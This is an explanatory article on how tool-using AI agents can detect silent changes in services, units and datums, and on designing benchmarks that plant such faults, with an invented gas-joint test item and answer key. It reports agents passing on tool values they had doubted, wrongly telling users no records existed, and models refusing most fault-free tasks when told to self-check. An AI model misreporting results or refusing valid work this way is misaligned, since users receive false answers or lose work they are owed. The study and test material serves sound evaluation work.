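
If there is a 1% chance that the note is stale, checking it is worthwhile only when L, the loss from a wrong answer, is above 695, about seven times the cost of solving the task. A wrong song title may not do that much harm, but a misdirected payment probably does. Checking loses its advantage when an answer depends on many records. In a simulation of such questions, checking every input took as much work as solving the task again.

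Deleting notes after a fixed time avoids the check but works less well. In a test with irregularly timed changes, agents that discarded notes after two, three or four attempts succeeded at most 70.1% of the time after a change. Agents using a version of the certificate method that also helps them repair rejected notes succeeded 89.1% of the time.

GitHub (2026) already uses a similar check commercially. It stores facts about a repository for its coding agent, Copilot, with citations of the supporting lines of code. Before using a fact, the agent reads those lines in the current version of the code, which the company says adds no significant delay. Developers merged 90% of the agent's proposed changes when it had this memory and 83% when it didn't. That comparison shows the value of having a memory, but not how much the check contributes, because no group used the memory without the check.

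The citations also point only to code in the repository, so the check can't detect a change in an outside service. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. Copilot also remembers users' personal preferences, which have no supporting code to reread, so the agent judges for itself whether they still apply.

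## Ways for an agent to find out that an assumption is stale

Copilot can check a saved fact by rereading the code it came from. An agent that relies on an outside service can't read the service's code, so it needs other evidence that its assumptions still hold.

| Evidence | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared version, date or schema | Changes that the owner records | Changes that the owner doesn't record | Almost nothing per check |
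| An invariant among results | Answers that contradict one another | Changes that alter all the answers consistently | A few extra queries |
| A control value from outside | Changes that move the known value by more than the tolerance | Changes that leave that value where it was | Finding a reliable value and keeping it current |
| An independent second source | Disagreements, even about values nobody knew beforehand | Errors that both sources share | A second service, and false alarms from ordinary differences |

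A change of unit that the owner doesn't declare can get past both of the cheap methods, the declaration and the invariant.

### Declared versions and schemas

An agent can compare today's version number or tool schema with a saved copy in one line of code, without a model call. The date filters that select an old statute also depend on information that owners declare. But owners declare little in a form that software can check. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public descriptions of web services. Only 15.2% of the parameters had a constraint that software could enforce, such as a list of allowed values or a numerical limit. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one constraint appeared only in prose.

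The researchers then sent altered requests to live services from 27 companies. When the schema contained the constraint, all 111 faulty requests produced an error. When only the prose did, 44 of 61 failed silently. Nearly all the errors came from a gateway that compares each request with the schema before passing it on. (The company that runs the gateway is affiliated with the researchers, as they disclose.)

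One of the services searches for people by job and size of employer. A correct request for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 people. The same request found nobody when it used `vice_president` instead of the service's own term, `vp`. When the range was written as `51-200` instead of `51,200`, the service dropped the filter and found 160,884 people, the same number as with no range at all.

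Agents can't guess which terms a filter accepts if nobody has written them down. When the description of a department filter gave only one example, "executive", 12 models used an unrecognised term in all 88 of their calls. When the schema listed the accepted terms, none of 89 calls had this problem. In complete tasks, 94 runs ended with an empty result. The agents tried another value in only 11 of those runs and never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94 runs, they told the user that no such people existed.

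A schema can also go stale. If the service replaced the department term `it` with `technology` but didn't update the schema, the gateway would reject the new term and accept the old one. Version numbers rise even for changes that don't affect the agent, so an agent that stopped work at every new version would raise many false alarms.

### Answers that must agree with one another

An invariant can prove that a result is wrong even when nobody knows the right answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes SilentGuard, a harness that tests a service's answers in this way. For a count with two conditions, A and B, it uses the identity

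N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

where N is the number of records the service reports. The harness sends the two extra queries itself.

Suppose a catalogue holds 400 tissue samples. Of these, 100 are tumours and 300 passed quality control, including 60 of the tumours. An agent asks how many tumours passed.

| Query | Correct service | Quality filter ignored | Tumour filter ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
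| Tumour and passed | 60 | 100 | 300 |
| Tumour and not passed | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Tumour | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Does the identity hold? | Yes | No, 100 + 100 is not 100 | Yes, 300 + 100 = 400 |

If the service ignores the quality filter, all three queries return the same number, so the first two counts add up to the third only if that number is zero. The identity still holds if the service ignores the tumour filter, so SilentGuard repeats the test for every condition. When it tests the tumour filter, "passed and tumour", "passed and not tumour" and "passed" all return 300, and the identity fails. This takes two extra queries per condition, or four here.

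The identity can also raise a false alarm. If 10 of the tumours have no quality status, many databases leave them out of the first two counts, which then add up to 90 instead of 100. Totals that change between queries also cause false alarms. The identity held on all 25 live queries the researchers tried, but that is a small sample.

The researchers tested 15 public research services, and 11 failed silently. Ten of those ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. The worst case was ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, which reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. Three services dropped a filter whose value contained a typo, and six of the 14 tested for page size returned fewer records per page than requested without reporting an error.

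An agent can test a single filter more simply by changing its value and checking whether the count changes. This test exposed 26 of 28 ignored filter names. It would also expose an old name that a service ignores after renaming a filter.

### Warning the agent or withholding the value

The researchers compared several ways to handle a number that fails a check, using 36 counting tasks and a catalogue of 400 made-up records. They built six kinds of fault into the service. With each fault, the service returned a normal-looking reply, and the fault persisted when the agent asked again. The table gives the percentage of runs with a fault that ended in a wrong count.

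| Response to a failed check | Average of seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no check | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Warning | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Warning, with permission to abstain | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| Harness withholds the value | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

A warning alone hardly helped the open models. In runs with an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but the models seem to have assumed that they had to give a number. A short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" lowered the average share of wrong answers to 18.2%, although individual models ranged from 0 to 59%. Allowing that answer without a check had almost no effect, and 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

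SilentGuard takes the decision away from the model. If a count fails the check twice, the harness replaces it in the reply with a notice that the value could not be verified. After that, it accepts a count only if the count has passed the check. It rejects any other number twice, then submits an answer for the agent saying that the count cannot be determined. The 1.7% is low partly because the researchers chose a check that can detect these six faults. On six other kinds of fault, which they wrote after finishing the method and tested without a model, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

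Blocking suspect counts doesn't help without evidence from extra queries. When a second model checked each count using only the request and reply, and the harness blocked the counts that model flagged as unreliable, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. When the second model also had the results of the extra queries, this fell to 6.1%. But when the harness only passed on the second model's assessment as advice, 71.2% were wrong.

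In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), Yang, Song and colleagues observed the same behaviour with other tools. They replaced correct results from a web search, a summarising model and a code runner with plausible wrong ones. Agents sometimes questioned a result in their reasoning, and even stated the right value, but still gave the user the wrong one. Instructions to verify results reduced this with all three tools, unlike Kraishan's instruction to check after every call. Labelling search results as unreliable helped a little.

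The three GPT-5.6 models show that greater ability doesn't remove the problem. Without a guard, they gave wrong counts in 70.2% of runs on average, and Sol had the highest rate. A warning corrected most of Sol's errors but not Terra's or Luna's. When the researchers told the models to run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but correct answers on fault-free tasks also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%. The models apparently refused most tasks. With SilentGuard, they answered 98.1% of the fault-free tasks correctly. The researchers ran these tests on a company's internal system and can't release the logs.

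On nine of the real services, the researchers gave agents documentation in which one filter had a slightly wrong name. Open models gave wrong answers in 89.8% of runs without a guard and 21.3% with SilentGuard, while correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. Checking the request against the service's published list of parameters used the fewest resources and did just as well on its own, with 21.0% wrong, because it rejected the misnamed filter and the agent could then find the right one. For the GPT-5.6 models, SilentGuard lowered wrong answers from 57.8% to 8.9%.

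The parameter list did not help when a filter had a valid name but a value in the wrong format. For iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, the researchers' documentation gave dates in a format that the service silently ignores. With the list alone, every answer was wrong. SilentGuard also changed the filter's value to see whether the count changed, and this reduced wrong answers to 20.0% of runs. The agent answered correctly in only 2.9% of runs, and in the remaining 77.1% it said that it couldn't determine the count.

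### The price in unanswered tasks

SilentGuard can keep an agent from reporting a wrong count, but it doesn't supply the right one. In the counting tasks with a fault, agents using SilentGuard left 95.8% unanswered, compared with 9.6% without a guard. Their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some of these were lost on a service that ignored the word "not", where the original count could be right but one of the check's own queries failed.

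The open models got 84.9% of fault-free tasks right with or without SilentGuard, so its drawback depends on how common faults are. The researchers calculated that if a quarter of runs had a fault, agents using SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Without it, they would answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong.

In the runs with a fault, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers by 72.3 percentage points and correct answers by 14.0 points. Withholding answers is therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. This is probably true of most numbers that someone will act on. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) also supports withholding, since agents that kept receiving misleading tool results could do worse than the same agents with no evidence.

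Alternatively, the harness can repair the number by recounting with a different method. On the faults it was built for, this repair gave 57.3% correct answers and only 3.0% wrong ones, which is much more useful than a refusal. But on the new kinds of fault, it returned 102 wrong counts in 216 tasks and marked 49 of those wrong counts as verified. Automatic repair is therefore safe only for faults that someone has already identified and tested.

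SilentGuard makes no extra model calls, but its queries lengthened the average run with a fault from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds. Checking the conditions in random order and stopping at the first failure caught as many faults with 2.3 extra queries per faulty result instead of 5.2.

### Changes that leave every answer consistent

Suppose the tissue catalogue begins to count tubes instead of samples, and every sample fills two tubes. The three counts become 120, 80 and 200. Each is twice what the agent expects, but 120 + 80 is still 200, so the identity holds.

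The same thing happens with any change of unit that multiplies every value by a factor k. If a + b = c, then

ka + kb = kc

A change of units also leaves ratios and rankings the same, and an average still matches the readings it was calculated from. Hourly winds of 10, 12 and 14 knots average 12. In metres per second they are 5.1, 6.2 and 7.2, and they average 6.2. An agent that checks whether the service's average matches its hourly readings will find nothing wrong before or after the switch.

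A datum shift adds nearly the same amount, t, to every coordinate in a small area. Differences survive this, because

(a + t) − (b + t) = a − b

Every distance and area in the file therefore stays the same, as it would if the whole map were rotated. Prescott (1981) explains that when surveyors measure ground movement, measurements between the stations of a network show only how the stations have moved relative to one another. On a flat map, any shift east, shift north or rotation of the whole network remains unknown. Surveyors can determine these only with observations from outside the network, such as the direction of a star.

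Adding more internal checks doesn't help if the changed system still passes all of them. SilentGuard tested an extreme case, a service built to give wrong counts that always satisfy the identity. Checking every condition caught only 2.8% of its wrong answers.

An internal check can still work if it links the changed value to something that has not changed. Suppose the weather service also reports the wind on the Beaufort scale, which runs from 0 for calm to 12 for a hurricane. A wind of 12.5 knots is force 4, while 12.5 metres per second is force 6. If the reply contains both 12.5 and force 6, the speed can't be in knots. Some relations don't reveal a change. Switching from Celsius to kelvin adds 273.15 to every temperature, which changes the sums and ratios of readings but not the differences between them. Before relying on a relation, the designer of the check should apply the suspected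 change to both sides and see whether the relation breaks.

### Control values

An agent can check a service without relying on the service itself by using a control value, an input whose correct output is known from another source. PROJ, a widely used library that converts coordinates, has a test program called *gie* that works this way. Each test gives an operation, an input and the expected output. In one test, a point at 12° east and 55° north must convert to 691,875.63214 m east and 6,098,907.82505 m north on a certain grid. The default tolerance is half a millimetre.

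The test can only catch changes larger than its tolerance. In another example from the documentation, the grid has moved by 50 m, but the test passes because it allows a difference of 100 m. The program can also convert a point forwards and backwards many times and compare the result with the starting point. This only checks that the two conversions are consistent with each other, so the null transformations between Australia's datums would pass.

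For the monthly river survey, the control value would be the position of a surveyed mark on solid ground. If the drone's measurements of the mark usually vary by about 5 cm in each direction, a tolerance of 15 cm would produce false alarms in roughly 0.3% of readings, assuming normally distributed errors. A datum shift of 1.8 m would far exceed that tolerance.

An agent can detect a change by rechecking a known value, but only if the change would alter that value. Wind speed on a calm day is zero in both knots and metres per second, and a temperature of −40 is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The coordinates of a survey mark near the grid's origin barely change when the grid switches from the survey foot to the international foot. One mark is enough to reveal that the coordinates have changed, but the agent needs at least two, preferably far apart, to distinguish a shift from a rotation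 or a change of scale.

An agent can check whether its assumptions about a software library are stale by running edge inputs, which are chosen to reveal a documented change, and comparing the results with stored answers. Derivation certificates also compare a new answer with a stored one, but the stored answer came from the same source, so this comparison can show that the source has changed but not whether it was ever right.

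Live readings are harder to check because nobody knows this morning's wind in advance. The agent can query a past date instead if the service has converted its archive, but the crane's owner then needs a reading taken that day with a hand-held instrument. Control values also go out of date. A road crew may disturb a survey mark, and a mark's published coordinates apply to only one datum, so the agent should store the datum and date with the coordinates.

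### A second source

When there is no control value, an agent can send the same query to a second service. If one service reports a wind speed of 12.5 and the other reports 24.3, at least one number is not in the unit the agent assumed.

People who keep computers' clocks accurate have long compared time sources to find errors. *Network Time Protocol Best Current Practices* (Reilly, Stenn and Sibold, 2019) notes that when two time servers disagree, it is hard to know which is right without outside information. It recommends using at least four independent and diverse sources, so that three remain if one fails.

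Even a computer with four time sources can find them evenly split. Civil time occasionally gains a leap second to keep it in step with the Earth's rotation. Some operators insert the whole second at once, while others spread it over several hours, which is called leap smearing. Around the leap second of June 2015, many computers had two sources giving standard time and two giving smeared time, and could not determine which to follow. All four servers were working as their operators intended, but they followed different conventions, and the protocol has no standard way to tell a computer that a server is smearing. Going with the majority can't resolve such a disagreement, because the majority may also be using the old convention.

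The pattern of a disagreement can help identify its cause. If the ratio between two wind services is always about 1.94, one is probably reporting knots and the other metres per second. A constant difference suggests a change of origin, such as a datum shift. The navigators of the Mars Climate Orbiter could have found a ratio of 4.45 in the same way.

Two services with different names may not be independent. Reilly and colleagues warn that clocks from different makers can share a chipset or firmware, and therefore the same bug. Two weather services may resell readings from one station. If that station changes its unit, both services will change and their readings will still match. Using a second source also means paying for another subscription, and its instrument may be in a windier place, so the agent needs a tolerance for legitimate differences.

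An agent can check a tool's result against the answer its model gives without the tool, but agents often abandon that answer when the two conflict. When Yang and colleagues altered web search results, the 14 models they tested adopted the false answer on 56.4% of the questions they had answered correctly without the tool. All 14 had named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey named in the altered results. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer in 33 to 40% of cases.

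Telling agents to trust their memory more would cause the opposite error. After a real change of unit, they would reject correct tool output because their memory is stale. An agent can use its memory to notice a conflict, but it needs outside evidence to resolve it.

### How often to check

Checking a control value before every action is the safest policy, and it makes sense for payments or crane lifts that nobody can undo. For routine work, checking on a schedule may use fewer resources. The following example calculation uses invented figures.

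Let c be the cost of one check, T the number of days between checks, r the average number of relevant changes per day, and L the loss for each day that a change goes unnoticed. The checks cost c/T per day. If a change is equally likely at any moment between two checks, it goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average and costs LT/2. The total expected cost per day is therefore

c/T + rLT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + rL/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

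T = √(2c/(rL))

Suppose a check costs $2, the service changes once every 200 days on average, and an unnoticed change costs $500 a day. The interval between checks that minimizes expected cost, T, is then √(4/2.5), or about 1.3 days, and the expected cost is $3.16 a day. Checking every hour would cost about $48 a day, and checking once a week about $9. Checking daily would cost $3.25, so rounding T to a convenient interval adds little.

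Nobody will know r precisely, but the square root reduces the effect of a wrong estimate. If changes are four times as frequent as estimated, the best interval is half as long as the one calculated, and an owner who keeps to the original schedule pays 25% more than necessary.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Changes come at random times and at a steady rate. If the owner has announced a date, the agent should check on that date.
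- Losses build up evenly. One dropped load could cost more than years of checks.
- Nobody else notices the change first, and someone corrects the assumption as soon as the check fails.
- Every check detects the change and never raises a false alarm.

The last assumption is the easiest to relax. If 2% of checks raise a false alarm and each false alarm costs $100 to investigate, the effective cost of a check rises from $2 to $4 and the best interval rises to about 1.8 days. If a check has only a 50% chance of detecting a change, independent of earlier checks, the change goes unnoticed for 1.5T on average and the best interval falls to about 0.7 days. But checking more often doesn't help if the check can't detect that kind of change at all. For example, an owner who checks sums every hour still won't discover a change of unit.

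### Who notices in practice

In Wu's study of a personal-assistant agent, a person reading the output was the best way to detect failures. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks on its settings and behaviour. Over eight weeks, these missed 22 failures, which went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. At the hypothetical loss of $500 a day, a 60-day failure would cost $30,000, compared with at most about $630 with a check about every 1.3 days.

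Users found roughly 70% of these failures, for example by noticing that a daily digest looked shallow or that an expected analysis had not arrived. Software tests found almost none, partly because the study excluded failures that a test caught at once. The system also had only one operator, who was unusually attentive and classified the failures with the help of an AI system. Most of the failures arose inside the system rather than from a change in an outside convention. The 70% figure is therefore only an example, and the rate in other systems may differ.

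People who read an agent's output can notice when a digest has too little in it, because they know what a good one looks like. They are less likely to notice a plausible number in the wrong unit unless they can check the facts themselves. For example, if an agent uses wind speed to decide each day whether a crane can operate, the driver can compare the decision with the wind they feel, but a manager who reads it in an office can't. An agent can make such errors easier to spot by reporting the number, its assumed unit and its source along with the decision.

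Automated checks were better at preventing repeat failures than first ones. In Wu's review of 15 of the failures, the checks already in place would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system. A check written after a unit changes should therefore catch the next change of that unit, but perhaps not a change of time zone.

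Wu also had a language model review the previous day's output. It found real faults, including a fabrication, but it had two bugs of its own and once wrongly reported that a complete text was cut off.

The checks themselves can fail silently. During the 60-day backup failure, the computer's security system blocked several diagnostic tools, and the operators read their empty output as normal. In another incident, 67 checks had run empty code for months and passed every time. Wu's team discovered this only when they deliberately introduced a fault that a new check should have caught, and the check still passed.

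## Testing whether an agent notices a silent change

People can test an agent by changing a reference system without telling the agent and watching what it does. Wu's team tested its checks in the same way, by planting a fault. A careless test can pass an agent that notices nothing, or fail one that had no way to notice.

### Building the test

The tester starts with a real change that its owner documented, such as the new rounding in Python's `sum()`. The documentation shows the right answer before and after the change. Using a real change also avoids testing for faults that never occur. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace errors in data pipelines, compared planted faults with ten real incidents. The two sets had no type of fault in common, and the real incidents were nearly all mistakes in a pipeline's logic that silently produced wrong results. The models still ranked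 in the same order on both sets. Planted faults may therefore be good enough for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to how often a model will fail in practice.

Testers who built the detector should let someone else choose the change. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract values from datasheets, planted failures by withholding exactly the tools whose use its detector checks for. The detector found every failure, which the paper says was "by construction".

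Next, the tester runs the old and new versions on the item's own data and confirms that the answers differ by more than the scoring tolerance. If they don't, an agent with an outdated assumption gets full marks. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) applies the same rule when it redirects calls to the wrong tool. That tool has to behave differently from the right one, or the planted fault has no effect.

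Each episode (one run of an agent through a task) that contains a change needs a matching episode without the change, because otherwise an agent that raises an alarm every time would get a perfect score. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, changes only one tool reply, so researchers can trace a difference in behaviour to that reply.

Pairing each altered run with a clean run of the same task also shows how often the agent would have been wrong anyway. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs, the agents were wrong in 74.5% of the altered runs and 52.4% of the clean ones, so the wrong argument accounts for only about 22 percentage points.

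In some episodes, the older version should be the correct one to use, as with the crane's wind log from before the change of unit. If the newest version is always right, an agent can pass by always picking it.

The tester then removes the announcement but leaves evidence that the agent could find. An agent whose prompt mentions the new unit only has to read it, while an agent with no way to tell the old version from the new one can only be right by luck. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes MIRAGE, a benchmark in which agents get instructions that may be wrong, for example because a road on the route has closed. A program confirms that each altered task still has a solution, and the surroundings always contain clues to the problem. Five people also attempted a sample of the tasks. A tester can do a similar check by trying to solve the item with only the agent's files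 and tools.

Before any agent runs, the tester writes down the correct response to every episode, including those where the agent should abstain. A tester who decides afterwards may be tempted to count a vague warning as a success. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* graded each answer as correct, unknown or wrong. Its researchers recorded their predictions in advance, and their software would not start a planned run if anyone had changed the code. The instructions should permit the agent to abstain in every episode, because that permission strongly affected how agents responded to warnings in the same study.

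A test should separately score whether the agent notices the change, whether it acts on it, and whether the final result is correct, much as Kraishan measured detection separately from recovery. An agent can notice a change and then ignore it, as STALE's questions about outdated memories showed. It can also miss the change and still give the right advice because it is always cautious.

### A worked item: digging near a gas joint

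This invented test item uses the offset between Australia's two datums, rounded as before to 1.0 m east and 1.5 m north. A city plans to dig up valve 17. The crew may dig by machine only if the nearest gas joint is more than 1.0 m away horizontally. The agent has to report the distance and say whether the crew may use a machine or must dig by hand. If it can't tell from the files, it may say so.

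The folder contains four files:

- `valves.geojson`, the city's map layer, with valve 17 at 1000.0, 2000.0
- `gas_july.geojson`, a contractor's latest survey, with the nearest joint at 1001.0, 2001.5
- `marks.csv`, the published positions of two survey marks in both GDA94 and GDA2020
- `notes.md`, the agent's own note from an earlier job, which reads "Both layers are WGS 84. Compare directly."

Both layers are labeled WGS 84 and include the two survey marks. The agent can open files, run Python with GeoPandas and PROJ, and submit an answer. It has no web access because search results could differ between runs.

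Until June, the contractor's WGS 84 coordinates matched GDA94, and the city's still do. The contractor switched to GDA2020 in July, but the tester has removed the letter announcing the switch from the folder. Because of this change, the joint is at 1000.0, 2000.0 in the city's frame, directly below the valve. An agent that follows its note calculates a horizontal distance of √(1.0² + 1.5²) = 1.8 m and lets a machine dig onto a gas joint.

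The two survey marks suggest that the city's layer uses GDA94 and the contractor's uses GDA2020. One mark is at 500.0, 800.0 in the city's layer and at 501.0, 801.5 in the contractor's, and `marks.csv` lists these as its GDA94 and GDA2020 positions. The other mark, 3 km away, is offset by the same amount between the two layers.

In the unchanged twin, the valve and the joint keep the same coordinates. Only the marks in the contractor's layer differ, and they match GDA94. Both layers then use the same datum, and the true distance is 1.8 m. An agent can't tell the two episodes apart without looking at the marks.

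In a third episode, the agent must determine whether the crew was allowed to use a machine on 10 June. The folder now also contains the contractor's June file, which is in GDA94 and has the joint at 1001.0, 2001.5. An agent that applies July's datum to this file gets 0.0 m and reports a breach that never happened. In a fourth episode, one mark in the contractor's layer matches GDA94 and the other matches GDA2020, so nobody can tell which datum the joint is in.

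| Episode | Noticing | Acting | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Says that the layers use different datums | Converts one layer before measuring | 0.0 m, dig by hand |
| Unchanged | Does not claim that they differ | Measures without converting | 1.8 m, machine allowed |
| Past job | Recognises that the June file is in GDA94 | Measures without converting | 1.8 m, machine was allowed |
| Undecidable | Says that the marks conflict | Does not choose a datum | Abstains and gives both distances |

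Each cell is worth one point, and a distance may be off by up to 0.1 m. If an agent opens the marks in the unchanged episode and finds that they agree, this doesn't count as a false alarm, because checking them was sensible.

An agent that follows a simple habit gets at most two of the four final results right. Following the old note works in the unchanged episode and the past job. Applying the newest datum in any of the contractor's files works in the changed and unchanged episodes. Always refusing works only in the undecidable episode.

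### A ladder of hints

An agent that fails the changed episode may have missed the clue, or it may be unable to convert coordinates at all. To find out which, the tester repeats the episode with stronger hints:

1. No hint.
2. "Check your inputs before you answer."
3. "The two layers may not use the same reference frame."
4. "Both layers contain survey marks, and marks.csv gives their published positions."
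5. "Since 1 July, the contractor's coordinates have matched GDA2020."

If the agent fails even with the last hint, its failure without a hint can't show whether it noticed the change. If it succeeds only from the third level on, it could do the work but didn't think to check. The unchanged twin needs the same hints, because they might just make the agent convert more often. The last hint must also be true for the twin, so there it becomes "The contractor's coordinates still match GDA94."

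Chen and Arifuzzaman built DiscRun-Bench on this principle in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*. Each of its ten families of data-preparation tasks has a version that names no hazard and others that hint at a hazard, such as an unconverted unit or data missing from some sources. When they made Claude Haiku 4.5 plan for hazards before starting, the share of hazards it mentioned rose from about 0.74 to 0.90, so the model could evidently find many of the hazards it had missed.

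Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute part of the benefit of hints to a narrower choice of methods, which is separate from helping the agent notice a change. On one loan registry task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got partial credit after 19 rounds without a hint, but passed after 11 and 16 rounds in two hinted versions.

The tester should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, how GDA94 and GDA2020 differ. Accepting a false tool result doesn't by itself prove overreliance, because tools exist to supply what a model doesn't know, so Yang and colleagues looked separately at questions the models could answer without the tool.

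### Detection and false alarm rates

This table shows invented results for two agents that each completed 100 changed and 100 unchanged episodes, drawn from many different items.

| Invented results | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in 100 changed episodes | 60 | 95 |
| Alarms in 100 unchanged episodes | 20 | 90 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 95% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 90% |
| Difference | 40 points | 5 points |

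Agent B has the higher detection rate, but it raises nearly as many alarms when nothing has changed, so its alarms provide almost no evidence of a change.

Agent A's alarms would be less useful at work than in the test, where half the episodes contain a change. Suppose that only 20 of every 1,000 jobs follow a change. Agent A would raise an alarm in 12 of those 20 jobs, and false alarms in 196 of the other 980. Only 12 of its 208 alarms, about 6%, would be real, and the people who receive them may soon stop reading them.

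The other scores show where to improve the agent. Suppose agent A raised an alarm in 60 of 100 changed episodes, converted a layer in 45 of those 60, and got the right distance in 42. It failed to notice the change in 40 episodes, noticed but didn't convert a layer in 15, and made calculation errors in only 3, so better conversion software would hardly help it.

A measured detection rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 50 to 69% with 100 episodes, and about 39 to 78% with 20. Running a single item 100 times doesn't solve the small-sample problem, because the result describes only that item.

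### What existing benchmarks change

None of the five benchmarks compared here combines all these features. ToolQA-D, an early one, comes from *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They left the old tool descriptions in the prompt and had GPT-4 change the names, parameters and reply formats on the server. On the easier questions, a small Llama model trained only on the old tools got 70.2% right when nothing had changed and 20.4% when the tools had changed in ways it had never seen. The same base model, trained by trial and error on other changes, got 61.6%. But the server's replies often helped the model, since a wrong call returned an error and a call to a retired tool could return a message naming its replacement. New reply formats did little harm. None of the reported changes gave the same number a new meaning.

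In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) use ProEvolve to change a whole shop or airline booking system step by step. They first add new functions, then add shortcuts to existing data, and then remove tools. They score the facts that the agent obtains at each stage of a task and ignore the order of its calls, which is sensible when several sequences of calls can lead to the same answer. In the shop, GPT-5 succeeded at 56% of these stages in the original system and 45% after tools were removed, while its average number of tool calls rose from 8.1 to 20.6. Giving models their history from an earlier version usually reduced the number of calls but often lowered success. The researchers generated tasks separately for each version, so some of these differences may come from the tasks. They leave changes in how a tool behaves, the kind most likely to be silent, to future work.

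ToolMaze comes closer to testing whether an agent notices a silent change. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 400 tasks and ran each one without a fault and with four kinds of fault. The tool returned either an error or a plausible wrong value, either once or on every call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of the tasks without a fault but only 5.8% when a tool returned a wrong value once. The latter figure rose to 27.8% when the prompt warned that tools might fail and suggested how to recover. The researchers used this warning only in runs with a fault, so the results don't show whether it would also have made agents distrust correct values.

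| Benchmark | What changes | Is it silent? | What the researchers score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolQA-D, Chen and colleagues | Tool names, parameters and reply formats | Partly, since many old calls return an error | Task success |
| ProEvolve, Li and colleagues | Tools and data fields, in linked versions | Mostly not | Success at each stage, turns and tool calls |
| ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues | One tool's reply, once or on every call | In two of the four kinds of fault | Task success, recovery and wasted calls |
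| DiscRun-Bench, Chen and Arifuzzaman | Nothing, but the data contain hidden hazards | Yes, in the versions without a hint | Correct data and stated caveats, separately |
| MIRAGE, Fu and colleagues | The instructions, or the surroundings they describe | No announcement, but the agent can run into the change | Task success |

MIRAGE also runs some tasks with no instructions, for comparison. In its navigation tasks, GPT-4o mini did worse with directions that a change had made wrong than with no directions, reaching the goal in 24% of runs compared with 32%. With correct directions, it reached the goal in 63% of runs.

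DiscRun-Bench comes closest to testing whether an agent can keep using an older version. One of its hazards is look-ahead, where an agent uses information that was not yet available on the date in question.

Other tests announce the change. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) renamed and merged an agent's tools but updated the prompt to match. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) changed the rules of a grid game partway through, but the agent's log could record the event as "ENV SHIFT". Both experiments measure how well agents adapt to a change after being alerted to it.

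### Whether planted faults show what they claim

In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can overinterpret tests with planted faults. To claim that an agent relied on false information despite contrary evidence, a tester has to show that the agent received the evidence before first using the information. That often depends on which calls the agent chooses to make.

In one test, an agent tries to change a flight reservation. The tool reports success, but the reservation stays the same. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again before it tells the customer that the flight has changed, but it may check only afterwards or not at all.

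Across five models, agents accepted the false report in 101 of 141 such runs. The evidence never appeared in 57 of these 101 runs. It appeared too late in 27 and in time in 17, so only those 17 can support the claim that an agent ignored evidence it had. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted the false report in all its runs but never reread the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna always reread the reservation before using the report and accepted the false report only once.

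Small details of the test also had a large effect. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation, the number of runs in which the agent saw the evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which it accepted the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

This criticism doesn't apply to another test, in which a tool changed the return date of a round trip to one before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same reply, so the agents always had the evidence in time, but they still used the false date in all 149 runs.

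An agent that never checks for a silent change has also failed, because checking is part of the job, but it needs a different remedy from an agent that checks and ignores what it finds. In the worked item, the tester can tell the two apart by recording when the agent first reads the survey marks and when it first uses the distance. This only works if the agent can read the marks from the start. He and colleagues similarly admit a case only after showing that an agent using the normal tools could get the evidence in time.

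Gurram cites this criticism as concurrent work but does not answer it. Gurram's clean twins address a related objection by showing how much harm the planted error adds. Kaynar and colleagues address another, that simulated errors are artificial, by using real files and databases with faults that occur at a known point. Neither design shows whether an agent saw the contrary evidence before it acted.

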